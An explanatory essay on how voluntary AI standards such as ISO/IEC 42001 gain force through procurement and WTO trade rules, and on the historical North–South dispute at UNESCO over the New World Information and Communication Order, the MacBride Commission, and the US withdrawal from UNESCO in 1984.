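# Lessons for AI standards from earlier North–South disputes over information and technical rules

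## What are international standards, and when do countries accept them?

An international standard is a published specification that a recognised body has agreed. It is formally voluntary, but laws, contracts and trade rules may refer to it. Standards set the dimensions of shipping containers, the symbols on car dashboards and the way laptops join Wi-Fi networks. Since the 1970s, developing countries have disputed who writes the world's rules on news, telecommunications and industry, mainly in three organisations: UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture; the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications; and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a non-governmental body. The dispute now extends to artificial intelligence, where standards bodies are setting out what a well-run AI company should do.

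One of their documents is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and its sister body for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation handles the risks of the AI it builds or uses. No treaty obliges anyone to follow the standard, but a company can have an auditor certify that it does. The auditor checks how the company manages its AI and does not test whether a given model is safe.

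Certification to ISO 42001 is optional, but a firm that wants to sell AI to Microsoft has a strong reason to get it. Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) requires every supplier of AI systems to attest each year that it meets the company's data protection requirements, and to supply independent assurance on the section about AI. The supplier can either hire an assessor to check it against Microsoft's own text or submit an ISO 42001 certificate. Microsoft's purchasing tools check a supplier's status before an order can go forward, and a new supplier cannot start work until it has finished the process, according to the web page for Microsoft's *SSPA*. The supplier must pay for outside assurance either way, but other customers may also accept a certificate.

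### How a voluntary text becomes a requirement

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main treaties on trade between countries, distinguishes compulsory product rules from voluntary ones in its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. The agreement took effect on 1 January 1995 and binds every WTO member. The WTO's handbook on the agreement, *Technical Barriers to Trade* (2014), describes three kinds of measure. A technical regulation sets product requirements that sellers must meet by law. A standard comes from a recognised body and gives rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use", but compliance is voluntary. A conformity assessment procedure is the testing, inspection or certification used to check whether a product meets a regulation or standard.

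A standard can become compulsory when a government writes it into a regulation or bases a mandatory test on it. A buyer can have much the same effect by requiring the standard in a contract. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) groups government procurement rules with taxes and grants as the state's "power of the purse", which steers companies without banning anything by law. The paper classes standards as "soft law" and points to a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards. It reports that, with so many available, firms are unsure which to follow. When a large buyer or regulator names one, it settles that choice for the firms that want to sell to it or must follow its rules.

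Some developing countries have complained at the WTO about requirements that private companies and associations set for their supply chains. According to WTO staff, these countries object that the requirements are often stricter than the law, that they multiply quickly, and that nobody has to notify other governments of them, as a state must do with a draft regulation. Microsoft's rule for AI suppliers is one such private requirement. A government that thought the rule unfair to its own software firms would struggle to find anyone at the WTO to answer the complaint.

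### Who pays to write a standard, and who pays to adapt

ISO funds its central office through members' subscriptions and sales of the standards themselves, so a company usually has to buy a standard before it can follow it. Employers bear a larger expense, the time of the engineers, lawyers and managers who draft the documents. Companies pay for this because a standard that resembles what they already do saves them from changing. Governments have begun to help. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), from the United States Studies Centre in Australia, cites accounts that China has offered companies tax credits or subsidies based on how many experts they send or proposals they submit. It criticises such top-down direction but recommends that Washington and Canberra make work on standards eligible for research tax credits.

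Firms that had no part in drafting a standard bear the costs of adapting to it. They must buy the text, translate it, reorganise their work, train staff and find an auditor whose signature foreign customers trust. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, argues more generally that standards carry the assumptions of the people who write them, and everyone else bears the cost of fitting in. Early advantages compound, so the entrenched approach may simply be the one that came first. Schoemaker works on digital technology at the United Nations University and wants the UN to have a larger role in this field, but the argument does not depend on that preference.

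A country that adopts an international standard avoids the cost of writing its own, and its exporters can build one product for many markets. Shipping containers and bank cards work almost everywhere because they follow international standards. Poorer countries have usually wanted more say over standards and help in meeting them, rather than no standards at all.

### The trade rule that gives standards force

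The most important legal support for international standards is Article 2.4 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which forms part of the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*. When members need a technical regulation and a relevant international standard exists or is nearly complete, they "shall use them, or the relevant parts of them, as a basis" for the regulation. Members need not use a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as health, safety or national security, for instance because of a country's climate or a basic technological problem. Article 2.5 also encourages the use of international standards. If a regulation pursues one of the listed aims and follows an international standard, other members must presume that it does not create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, unless they can show otherwise.

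In 2002, Peru, a developing country, won a case under this clause against the European Communities, which allowed only one species of fish, common in European waters, to be sold in tins as "sardines". Peru exported a related Pacific species. A standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN's food standards body, let such fish be sold as sardines with a qualifying word, such as the country of origin. The WTO's Appellate Body, then its highest tribunal, ruled that Europe should have based its regulation on that standard. The judges also rejected Europe's argument that only standards adopted by consensus counted, which means a standard can bind a government that opposed its adoption.

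The agreement defines an international body only briefly, as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. In 2000 the WTO committee that oversees the agreement went further and adopted six principles for developing international standards:

- **Transparency:** the body makes its work programme, drafts and final texts easy for all interested parties to obtain, and leaves time for comments.
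- **Openness:** relevant bodies from at least all WTO members can join, without discrimination, at every stage of the work.
- **Impartiality and consensus:** every member has a real chance to contribute, and the process does not favour a particular supplier, country or region.
- **Effectiveness and relevance:** standards answer to actual market and regulatory needs and to current science, and do not distort competition.
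- **Coherence:** bodies avoid duplicating or contradicting one another's work.
- **The development dimension:** bodies take account of the obstacles that keep developing countries from taking part effectively, and look for tangible ways to help them do so.

The last of the six principles matters most to the countries of the South. It recognises that being allowed to take part is of little use to a country that cannot afford to attend. It is also the loosest of the six, since it sets no budget, quota or minimum number of participants. The ISO and IEC guide for their national members on applying the committee's decision, ISO (2019), contains only recommendations.

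Lawyers and officials disagree about which organisations the principles favour. Weiss (2016), in the magazine of the American standards body ASTM, takes them to mean that a standard is international because of the process that produced it, whatever the body is called. That reading suits the United States, where private associations such as ASTM write standards for world markets without national delegations. European Union law, by contrast, reserves the term "international standardisation body" for ISO, IEC and the ITU. In 2012, in a case that Mexico brought over American "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the Appellate Body used the principles to interpret the agreement's definition. It held that a regional agreement on dolphin protection was not an international standardising body, because countries could join only by invitation.

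Article 2.4 has limited reach over AI because the agreement covers goods, and customers buy much of today's AI as an online service. The WTO's separate agreement on services refers to international standards in weaker terms. Enforcement has also weakened. The Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in December 2019, after the United States blocked new appointments, and since then a government that loses a case has often been able to stall the ruling by appealing it. Contracts and national laws are therefore likely to do more than Article 2.4 to spread AI standards.

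### Three bodies with different rules

The organisations where North and South have fought over rules differ in who takes part and what obligations their decisions create.

| Body | Members | How it decides | Who pays | What its texts bind anyone to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO | States | One vote each; a simple majority for recommendations, two-thirds for conventions | Member states, through assessed contributions | Conventions bind the states that ratify them; recommendations are not binding |
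| ITU | States; companies can join its technical sectors | One vote for each state | Member states, which choose how much to contribute, and companies | Treaties bind the states that accept them; technical recommendations are voluntary unless national law adopts them |
| ISO and IEC | National standards bodies, one per country, some public and some private | Committees seek consensus, then ballot with one vote per national body | Members' subscriptions, sales of standards, and the employers of the experts | Nothing, until a law, contract or certification scheme refers to them |

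Countries with equal votes can still have unequal leverage because of how these organizations are funded. UNESCO assesses each country's dues, and under the *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022) a state loses its vote if its arrears exceed what it owes for the current and previous years together, unless the General Conference excuses it. At the ITU, each government decides how many "contributory units" to pay. The unit is 318,000 Swiss francs a year for 2026 and 2027, and members have chosen just under 356 units in total, which comes to about 113 million francs a year, or roughly 70 per cent of the 2026 budget. A rich country that dislikes the majority's decisions can choose fewer units or leave. A state that gives notice to UNESCO ceases to be a member on 31 December of the following year.

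The bodies also differ in how quickly their decisions are put into practice. When UNESCO's General Conference adopts a recommendation, each government must submit the text to its national authorities within a year and report on any action taken, but it need not implement the recommendation. An ISO or IEC standard can come into use without government action if enough buyers ask for it.

### Three tests of legitimacy

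Legitimacy here means that those who must live with a body's decisions accept them as rightly made. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, distinguished "input" legitimacy, which comes from the participation of the people a decision affects, from "output" legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. In 2013 Vivien Schmidt added "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on whether the process between the two is open, accountable and fair. These translate into three tests for an international body: who takes part, how it makes decisions, and whether anyone uses the result.

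Uptake of a standard is easier to observe than whether the standard solves problems, which was Scharpf's original idea, but it is a cruder measure. A firm may follow a standard because it thinks the standard is good or because its largest customer requires it. Exit helps to distinguish acceptance from compulsion, because governments that consider a process unfair sometimes leave the body, refuse to sign its result or take the work to another forum. But weak countries seldom have these options, so the fact that they stay is poor evidence of consent.

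ISO and IEC standards are very widely used. The United States Studies Centre reports that the two bodies' members represent about 97 per cent of the world's population and that, by a 2010 estimate, the bodies produced about 85 per cent of international product standards. Participation is less even. The centre compiled more than two decades of records on committee leadership and found European and other rich countries over-represented relative to their innovation. The gap would be wider still relative to population, since rich countries hold a larger share of the world's innovation than of its people. A developing country's exporters may thus depend on standards that nobody from their country helped to write. The centre saw no sign yet that any country had captured either body, and it judged the system to be working adequately.

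UNESCO had the opposite problem in the 1970s. Developing countries had enough votes there to demand a new balance in world news, but they could not make Northern governments and news agencies act on it.

### Who the "North" and the "South" are

The South has conducted most of its diplomacy through two groups. The Non-Aligned Movement held its first summit in Belgrade in 1961, when 25 states that wanted to stay out of the Cold War's military blocs met under leaders such as Josip Broz Tito of Yugoslavia, Jawaharlal Nehru of India and Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt. It now has about 120 members. The Group of 77 formed in 1964, at the end of the first United Nations Conference on Trade and Development in Geneva, when 77 developing countries agreed to bargain together on economic questions. It kept the name but now has more than 130 members. The groups' memberships overlap heavily, but the Non-Aligned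 Movement first focused on security and independence, while the Group of 77 first focused on trade and money.

China works with the second group under the joint name "Group of 77 and China". Schoemaker reports that in July 2026 a representative of Uruguay, speaking for both, said that the next divide "will increasingly be about access to the capacity to shape technology". Many of these countries already have a seat in the relevant meetings but, in Schoemaker's account, lack experts who can follow a technical negotiation, ministries able to form a position, and the money to send anyone.

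That description does not fit every country in the South. China is now the most active participant across ISO and IEC, and holds between five and 17 times as many leadership posts in their committees as it did a few decades ago. South Korea helped to found the Group of 77 but left after joining the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, in 1996. Singapore is still a member, though its income per head is higher than that of most European countries. Yugoslavia, a European country, helped to found both groups. The North is not uniform either, as the quarrel between Washington and Brussels over what counts as an international body suggests. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and its allies fitted neither label, though they often voted with the South.

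## What did developing countries demand at UNESCO?

During the 1970s, developing countries used their majority at UNESCO to demand a New World Information and Communication Order (NWICO), a programme to change the balance of world news and communication. Many had gained independence since 1945, but their newspapers still relied largely on news agencies based in New York, London and Paris for news of other countries, including their neighbours. Readers in the North also learned about developing countries largely through these agencies.

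### The complaint and its evidence

A news agency gathers reports and sells them to newspapers and broadcasters that cannot afford their own correspondents. *Electronic Colonialism* (McPhail, 1981) put the cost of posting one correspondent abroad at roughly $100,000 a year. Four agencies, the "Big Four", dominated the trade: Associated Press (AP) and United Press International (UPI) of the United States, Reuters of Britain and Agence France-Presse (AFP) of France. *Training Third World Journalists* (Garner, 1985), a study for a US State Department seminar, quotes a complaint by Frank Campbell, information minister of Guyana, that Reuters had until recently decided what Guyanese people knew about Trinidad, 350 miles away.

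Mustapha Masmoudi, Tunisia's secretary of state for information and the non-aligned countries' leading spokesman on the subject, said that almost 80 per cent of the world's news flow came from the major news agencies. A similar figure describes the direction of the flow rather than its source. According to Revolutions in Communication's *Global Media development 1940s–1970s*, at least 80 per cent of the world's news, films and programmes travelled from North to South. *Television Traffic: A One-Way Street?*, a 1974 study by Kaarle Nordenstreng and Tapio Varis for UNESCO, documented how widely American and British companies sold their programmes abroad.

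Campbell also complained about the content of the news. He cited surveys in which major American dailies carried 11 items from the industrial world for every one from developing countries. About a quarter of the news from developing countries concerned violence, disasters and other negative events, compared with less than 10 per cent of the news from developed countries.

Researchers who studied the South's own media got more mixed results. The American scholar Wilbur Schramm found that Asian newspapers and radio stations received far more stories about developing countries from Western agencies, and far more favourable ones, than they used. In 1981 Robert Stevenson and two colleagues reported, in work partly funded by UNESCO, that 40 to 50 per cent of the news in each developing region came from that region, only 20 to 25 per cent from Western Europe, and less from North America. Most of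 the agencies' reports had no discernible political slant. By then about 105 countries had government news agencies, which often relayed the Big Four's reports to local editors. These government agencies chose Western reports because these were more up to date, less ideological and better written, and sometimes added words such as "terrorist" or "liberator" before passing them on.

These findings weaken the charge that Western agencies filled the South's newspapers with Northern news. But Southern newspapers could still depend on those agencies, since a Nigerian editor might be reading about Ghana in a report from London. The findings also do not show what readers in New York saw, which depended on editors there. McPhail points out that several editors in turn could shorten, rewrite or drop a correspondent's report, so the agencies were only partly responsible for what was published.

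Nobody seriously disputed that developing countries had less equipment than industrial ones. By 1978 they had two-thirds of the world's people but less than half of its newspapers, and their daily circulation was a sixth of that of the industrial states. UNESCO recommended a minimum of ten newspaper copies and five radio sets for every 100 people; in 1960 the United States had more than 33 newspaper subscriptions and 70 radio sets for every 100. An American editor who toured four African countries for a press freedom group in the 1980s found reporters queuing for typewriters. Masmoudi also said that telephone and telegraph links still followed colonial trade routes, and that the tariffs favoured customers who sent news in bulk.

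### Free flow and balanced flow

The principle of the free flow of information holds that news and media should cross borders without government restriction. UNESCO's founders put "the free flow of ideas by word and image" into its constitution, and in 1946 the United Nations General Assembly called freedom of information a fundamental human right. Supporters argue that citizens cannot judge a government that controls what they read. In the mid-1970s Americans had a recent example in the Watergate scandal, where reporting had helped to force President Richard Nixon from office. In 1978 John Roberts, a Canadian minister, told UNESCO's members that governments cannot know what a society needs unless an informed public tells them.

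Supporters of the free flow of information also distrusted some of its critics. In *A New Order?*, an editorial for the magazine *Index on Censorship*, Lunghi (1981) counted barely 20 states with a free press. He wrote that the loudest critics of the developed countries' monopoly over information abroad were governments with a near-monopoly over it at home.

Critics of free flow replied that it protected those who already owned the presses and cables, and they asked for a "free and balanced flow". In July 1976, ministers of the Non-Aligned Movement, meeting in New Delhi, declared that where a few dominate the means of information, freedom of information becomes the freedom of those few to publish as they choose, and everyone else loses the right to inform and to be informed accurately. Nordenstreng, a Finnish media scholar, took part in the dispute as a supporter of the information order.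 In *The New World Information and Communication Order*, he finds three claims in the declaration: an unregulated market leads to monopoly and a new colonial dependence, a right to information is worth little without the material means to use it, and news ought to be objective and accurate.

The call for objective news caused the most trouble, because somebody has to judge whether a report is objective. Journalists could do so under their own codes of conduct, but only states could compel a foreign news agency to comply. A defender of free flow could therefore accept the first two claims and still fear that the last would lead to state control of reporting.

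Northern governments did not always follow the free-flow principle. Canada limited foreign television programmes to protect its own culture. After his 1978 speech, Roberts criticised American companies for dumping programmes on the Canadian market, and a Reuters reporter remarked that his position was identical to Masmoudi's. When asked about Canada, John Reinhardt, who led the American delegation, repeated that material could flow in both directions. McPhail, who taught in Canada, objected that this ignored the difference in size between the United States, with more than 200 million people, and Canada, with little more than 20 million.

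### The non-aligned news pool

At its Algiers summit in 1973, the Non-Aligned Movement declared that imperialism also operated in culture and society, and called for a review of the rates for sending press reports by cable. Participants at a symposium in Tunis in March 1976 spoke of the "decolonisation of information". At the Colombo summit that August, 87 members resolved that a new order in information was as vital as a new international economic order, the programme for fairer trade and development that the General Assembly had adopted in May 1974. Oil exporters had recently acted together to force up oil prices, and other developing countries hoped that unity would work for them too.

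The movement's practical response to the Big Four was a pool of national news agencies. Tanjug, the Yugoslav state agency, began running it in 1975, and the New Delhi meeting formally established it the following year. Member agencies contributed their reports and could use those of the others. *New Information Order* (Wolfe, 1980) quotes a 1978 essay by Olasope, who advocated the pool from an African perspective. Olasope argued that the existing system concentrated on developed countries, which owned all of it and used it to further their own interests.

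About 50 countries contributed to the news pool by 1978. McPhail found that their reports and those of the Western agencies could differ so much that two accounts of the same event seemed to concern unrelated matters. But critics described much of the pool's output as government press releases. The *International Herald Tribune* listed the pool's difficulties that year as political censorship, poor communications, too few trained journalists and members who were bitter enemies. The pool gave governments another outlet, but the government agencies in Stevenson's study mostly chose Western reports when they had the choice.

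### The declaration on the mass media

According to Lunghi, the Soviet Union made its own proposal at UNESCO in 1970 and 1972, asking governments to forbid the use of the media for war propaganda, racism and hatred among nations. Each government would decide for itself what counted as propaganda. Lunghi believed the real targets were foreign radio stations broadcasting into the Soviet bloc.

In December 1975, government experts met in Paris to turn the idea into a declaration. Bogdan Osolnik, a Yugoslav journalist and politician, recalls that almost all the Western delegates walked out in protest. In *The MacBride Report*, he attributes the adopted draft to a proposal from the non-aligned countries. The Soviet bloc and much of the South therefore supported the same text when UNESCO's General Conference met in Nairobi in 1976.

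Western delegations objected mainly to two parts of the draft declaration. One referred to a UN resolution that had called Zionism a form of racism. The other, Article 12, made states responsible for the international activities of all mass media under their jurisdiction. The Soviet Union could easily accept this because it already controlled its press, but an American or British government would have had to supervise legally independent newspapers and news agencies to comply. To avoid a walkout, the delegates in Nairobi postponed the declaration for two years. They also asked the director-general, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow of Senegal, to commission a study of the world's communication problems.

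A milder draft in 1978 gave states the duty to "ensure" that media directly under their jurisdiction complied with the declaration. Western governments objected again, and bargaining continued through the General Conference in Paris that autumn. Reinhardt offered American help with journalism training and satellite communication, then told reporters that Congress might not pay for it if the original text passed. Behind the scenes, a British journalist, a Peruvian journalist and diplomat, and Nordenstreng worked on the wording as go-betweens. In *MacBride Report as a Culmination of NWICO*, Nordenstreng (2010) says he represented the East as the elected president of a journalists' organisation based in Prague, but had no mandate from Moscow.

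On 18 November the committee voted by 55 to 40, with 16 abstentions, to wait for a compromise. The socialist countries had wanted to open the debate at once. Developing countries had enough votes to win, but so many abstained or sided with the West that the Soviet bloc lost. Four days later M'Bow presented a new text. McPhail, who attended the conference, recorded a show of hands of 90 to three in its favour, whereas Nordenstreng and American officials described the declaration as adopted by consensus.

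The compromise removed the article on state responsibility and the reference to the Zionism resolution. It changed the title from principles "governing the use of the mass media" to principles concerning their "contribution" to peace and human rights. It also added a provision that journalists must have freedom to report and the fullest possible access to information.

The South also kept much of what it had asked for. The first article of UNESCO's *Declaration on Fundamental Principles concerning the Contribution of the Mass Media* (1978) calls for "a free flow and a wider and better balanced dissemination of information". Later articles urge states to help the media of developing countries obtain resources, and ask professional bodies to consider the declaration when they write codes of ethics. Under Article 5, a soft form of the right of reply, people who think a report has seriously harmed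 their efforts for peace or against racism should have their point of view published too. But the article does not oblige any particular newspaper to print it, and the declaration has no means of enforcement.

The two sides judged the bargain differently. The opening statement at a U.S. House hearing praised the American delegation for meeting some legitimate concerns without sacrificing press freedom. Nordenstreng stresses that the developing countries secured the declaration even though the United States had hoped to play it down or even bury it.

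### The MacBride Commission

M'Bow appointed the International Commission for the Study of Communication Problems in 1977. Its 16 members served as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Its president was Seán MacBride, a former Irish foreign minister and co-founder of Amnesty International who had won both the Nobel and Lenin peace prizes.

The members included seven from non-aligned countries: Masmoudi, Osolnik, and others from India, Indonesia, Egypt, Nigeria and Zaire. The Latin American members were the Colombian novelist Gabriel García Márquez and Juan Somavía of Chile. Members from richer countries included Elie Abel, dean of Columbia University's journalism school, and Hubert Beuve-Méry, founder of *Le Monde*. Canada, Japan and the Netherlands each had a member. The Soviet member was Leonid Zamyatin, head of the state news agency Tass, and later Sergei Losev. Britain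 had no member, which McPhail took as a sign that power had shifted towards the developing countries.

The commission collected about 100 background papers. In his, Masmoudi asked for training and research, more attention to developing countries in the Northern press, and legal limits on abuses of the right to information. Abel defended a moderate Western position in his paper. According to Osolnik, the members' good personal relations let them argue openly and record their disagreements in the text.

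The commission's 1980 report, *Many Voices, One World*, made 82 recommendations. It urged each country to build a national news agency and a broadcasting network, and to develop its own book production and training facilities, so that it would rely less on foreign sources. The members had drafted an international code of ethics for journalists but could not agree on its content, or on whether the world needed one. They left codes to the profession, at national or regional level, without government interference. They rejected both government and commercial control of the media, and asked that foreign correspondents have free access to sources.

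The MacBride Commission declined to recommend a special protected status for journalists. MacBride had long wanted journalists to have protection similar to that of diplomats, but most of the other members feared that any body granting protection would first have to decide who counted as a journalist, and could then impose rules on them.

Several members attached comments to the report. Losev objected to a call for the abolition of censorship because he considered censorship a matter for each country's own laws. Abel objected to the report's view of commercial media, writing that the commission had seen no evidence that market considerations necessarily harmed the flow of communication. Members also disagreed over how far the law should limit the concentration of media ownership. García Márquez and Somavía warned that money and training alone would not solve the problem, and that a "Marshall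 Plan" for communications, named after American aid to post-war Europe, would spread Western values and serve transnational companies. They still valued the report as "more of a negotiated document than an academic presentation".

Academic supporters of the information order were more critical of the commission. The Dutch scholar Cees Hamelink argued that it had underestimated transnational corporations, which might well end up running any new order. Nordenstreng criticised the commission for leaving the order undefined.

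### The Belgrade resolution of 1980

UNESCO's members came closest to a definition at the General Conference in Belgrade in October 1980. By consensus, they resolved that the order "could be based, among other considerations, on" eleven points:

1. an end to the present imbalances and inequalities;
2. an end to the harmful effects of certain monopolies, public or private, and of excessive concentration;
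3. the removal of obstacles, inside and outside countries, to a free flow and a better balanced spread of information;
4. a plurality of sources and channels;
5. freedom of the press and of information;
6. freedom for journalists and other media professionals, "a freedom inseparable from responsibility";
7. the ability of developing countries to improve their own position through equipment, training, infrastructure and media suited to their needs;
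8. a sincere will among developed countries to help them;
9. respect for each people's cultural identity and each nation's right to inform the world about its interests and values;
10. the right of all peoples to take part in international exchanges of information on equal and just terms;
11. the right of the public, of ethnic and social groups and of individuals to use information sources and take an active part in communication.

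The resolution's list included the South's points on inequality, equipment and culture, and the West's on press freedom and plural sources. Its reference to "public or private" monopolies could apply to either Tass or Reuters. Under a separate clause, the order "should" rest on the principles of international law in the UN Charter. Nordenstreng considers that clause the most important in the resolution, because it placed the media within a framework of law between states.

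Western delegates accepted the text with reservations. William Harley, the American negotiator, worried that formally linking journalists' freedom to their responsibility might lead someone to define that responsibility in detail. Lord Gordon-Lennox, for Britain, regretted the list's omissions, including freedom from censorship, free movement and access to unofficial sources. He also thought it dwelt too much on the rights of countries and too little on those of individuals.

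Venezuela then proposed that M'Bow begin studies towards a set of fundamental principles for the new order, which UNESCO had still not defined after ten years of debate. The principles might later become a declaration. The committee approved the proposal by 51 votes to six, with 26 abstentions. The United States, Canada, Britain, Switzerland, Japan and New Zealand voted against.

### Three demands under one name

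Diplomats spoke of a "new international information order", a "new world information order" and several variants before "world information and communication order" took hold. The subject also widened from the dominance of a few news agencies to communication more generally, as a Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation (1981) editorial noted. Osolnik understood the order as a gradual change in relations between nations, and between groups within them, rather than as a model that anyone could install. Western governments preferred to see it as the existing system with more news flowing in more directions. After the Belgrade conference, the American official Sarah Goddard Power welcomed progress in turning UNESCO away from "Soviet-inspired ideological approaches", while Yuri Kashlev, her Soviet counterpart in the debate, called the conference a major victory for the socialist and developing countries.

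Much of the confusion came from the fact that the name covered three separate demands.

Demands for infrastructure and training had the widest support. The General Assembly had called for help to the media of poorer countries as early as 1952, and in 1978 Scandinavian governments gave $4 million for communication in Africa. The United States backed this kind of aid because it could expand the South's media without regulating content. Some Southern governments suspected the aid was meant to buy their silence on their other demands. UNESCO's members met at Belgrade and set up the International Programme for the Development of Communication, a clearing house for technical help under a council of governments. Many developing countries also wanted an international fund, but the United States refused to pledge money to one in advance.

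Countries such as Tunisia, India and Yugoslavia led the Non-Aligned Movement's campaign for fairer news coverage. Carlsson, a Swedish scholar of the dispute, lists the virtually one-way flow of news among the South's main complaints. Many Western academics and left-leaning politicians sympathised. Judith Hart, the British minister for overseas development, told the 1978 conference that competition pushed newspapers towards sex, crime and sensation at the expense of the truth, but she opposed any role for the state in correcting them.

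Fewer governments backed state powers over journalists, chiefly those of the Soviet bloc and those in the South that already controlled their own press. A UNESCO conference of Latin American and Caribbean governments in San José in 1976 recommended codes of ethics with some form of official sanction. But the South was divided. Nordenstreng counts Sri Lanka, Tunisia and Venezuela among the moderates who worked for the 1978 compromise, and the commission's seven non-aligned members joined in a report that condemned interference with the press.

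Authoritarian governments gained by presenting all three demands as one, because they could use complaints about unfair coverage to excuse censorship. At the 1978 conference a delegate from Uganda, then ruled by the dictator Idi Amin, protested that a hostile foreign press had used its technical advantage to spread falsehoods about his country. That autumn Tanzania kept foreign journalists out of a summit of African leaders, and Iraqi police excluded a British reporter from a conference in Baghdad. During the Belgrade meeting Zambia arrested a French agency journalist who had accurately reported on a threatened coup. Lunghi accused governments of deliberately mixing the shortage of resources with the question of whether states should regulate reporters.

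Opponents of the programme mixed the questions of equipment and control too. Western press campaigners often treated the whole information order as a plan for censorship, and some objected even to the word "balanced" because it implied that somebody would do the balancing. They also made help with equipment depend on the outcome of the argument about control. George Beebe, who spoke at the 1978 conference for the World Press Freedom Committee, an alliance of 32 journalistic organisations, described its training projects in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean. He warned that their funders would lose enthusiasm if the declaration passed unamended.

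## Why did the new information order collapse?

In October 1980, UNESCO's members agreed at Belgrade on eleven points for a new information order and an accompanying programme of technical help. The United States left UNESCO at the end of 1984, and Britain followed a year later. In 1989 UNESCO adopted a communication strategy centred on the free flow of information. Nordenstreng recalls that by the 1990s people at UNESCO were not supposed to mention the order.

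### The press organises

American newspaper publishers founded the World Press Freedom Committee in 1976, and it first targeted that year's conference of Latin American and Caribbean governments in San José. In Nordenstreng's account, the committee made the idea of a national communication policy so controversial that UNESCO's work on it lost momentum. Some people in Washington preferred to bargain. In a staff report for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Kroloff and Cohen treated a new order of some kind as inevitable and argued that the United States didn't have to lose by it.

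A meeting UNESCO hosted in Paris in February 1981 gave the press campaign new material. Pierre Gaborit, a French academic, proposed an international commission that would issue identity cards to journalists on dangerous assignments and could withdraw them from anyone who broke professional rules. The participants did not adopt the plan, which resembled one the MacBride Commission had rejected the year before, but Western editors still saw it as a licensing system for reporters.

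Three months later, news executives from some 20 countries met for three days at Talloires, in the French Alps. M'Bow, UNESCO's director-general, spoke there, stressing the importance UNESCO attached to a free flow of information between developed and developing countries and pointing to the new aid programme (*Address by Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, Director-General of UNESCO*, 1981). On 17 May the executives adopted the Declaration of Talloires. They called on UNESCO to stop trying to regulate news content or write rules for the press, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *West's media admonish UNESCO*. They also rejected any international code of ethics, any licensing of journalists and any special protected status for them.

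The MacBride Commission had not recommended a code or a protected status either, but unlike the editors, it had wanted UNESCO to keep working on the subject.

Congress sided with the editors and in 1982 barred American money for UNESCO if the organisation implemented any policy to license or censor journalists or impose compulsory codes on them. The State Department reported in February 1983 that UNESCO was not implementing any such policy. That autumn press representatives from the Americas, Europe, Asia and Africa met again at Talloires and, according to the *Documento final de la reunion de Talloires* (1983), unanimously reaffirmed the declaration.

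### Money for the communication programme

Under the Belgrade bargain, the International Programme for the Development of Communication was supposed to bring developing countries equipment and training. Nordenstreng traces the programme to the American offer in 1978 of help with journalism training and satellites. Western governments hoped practical projects would draw attention away from arguments about news content.

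A council of 35 governments chose the projects, but nobody had to pay for them. A government could give to a common account, which the council divided up, or pay for a particular project of its choice. Many donors preferred the second option. From the start, requests came to many times the money available.

By UNESCO's later count, the programme raised a little over $100 million in roughly its first three decades and supported more than 1,500 projects in about 140 countries. That is less than $70,000 a project, which was not enough to keep one correspondent abroad for a year, by McPhail's 1981 estimate. Grants of this size could train journalists or equip a small newsroom, but they could not build a news agency to rival Reuters.

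The United States took part in the programme and signed a memorandum about it with UNESCO on 30 September 1983. In December, as the country prepared to leave UNESCO, the State Department called the programme important and wanted to find a way to keep taking part.

### The American notice

In mid-1983 the Reagan administration began a six-month review of US membership in UNESCO. According to a State Department cable to the embassy in Paris, held in the Reagan Library's *France (12/26/1983-01/17/1984)* file, President Reagan decided to give notice of withdrawal, participate fully for the required year, and watch for "significant progress" on American complaints. Two diplomats delivered the letter, signed by Secretary of State George Shultz, to M'Bow's office. Time's *Waving Goodbye to UNESCO* reports that M'Bow barely glanced at it before promising to read it "with great interest".

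*United States informs UNESCO of intent to withdraw* records the State Department's three public reasons for leaving: UNESCO had politicised almost every subject it dealt with, had shown hostility to the free market and the free press, and had let its budget grow without restraint. In the cable, the department objected more specifically that UNESCO was the only UN agency that had just passed a 1984–85 budget with substantial programme growth. It also objected that UNESCO was still pressing for the information order, which it considered a direct threat to a free press, and was promoting collective rights at the expense of individual ones.

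In the cable, the department also reviewed what the United States would lose in UNESCO's fields of work by leaving. It valued the literacy work and the campaigns to save monuments, but thought it could support such work in other ways. In communications, it saw almost nothing of value to the United States apart from the aid programme.

In his letter, Shultz conceded that many of the recent efforts at reform, both M'Bow's and America's, had been productive, and he thanked M'Bow for helping to bring about the results of the General Conference that ended in November. But he argued that if those results were the best UNESCO could do as it was then governed, there was little hope that it would return to its founding principles.

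The cable gave diplomats an answer for anyone who asked how the decision might be reversed. Washington wanted better programme evaluation, tighter budgeting and procedures to limit political diversions. It also wanted structural changes to stop the "suppression" of minority views, by which it meant those of the United States and the West. Those changes would have required the majority to give up some of the power that came from one vote per country.

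### Reviews, reactions and the bill

Many of the people Congress and the administration consulted thought the United States should stay in UNESCO. The US National Commission for UNESCO, an advisory body that linked the organization to American schools, universities and civic groups, voted 41 to eight for continued membership shortly before the United States gave notice of withdrawal. Leonard Sussman of Freedom House, a long-standing critic of the information order, also opposed leaving and wanted to fight for reform from within. He told Kroeger that about 15 years of American reluctance, even apathy, had helped produce the faults Washington was now attacking, and that a year after the notice not even close allies had received a specific list of grievances.

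On 13 July 1984, Gregory Newell, the US assistant secretary responsible for international organisations, sent M'Bow a letter with detailed suggestions for reform, according to an agenda in the CIA's declassified files for a meeting of officials that November. Half of the year in which UNESCO might have changed Washington's mind had already passed.

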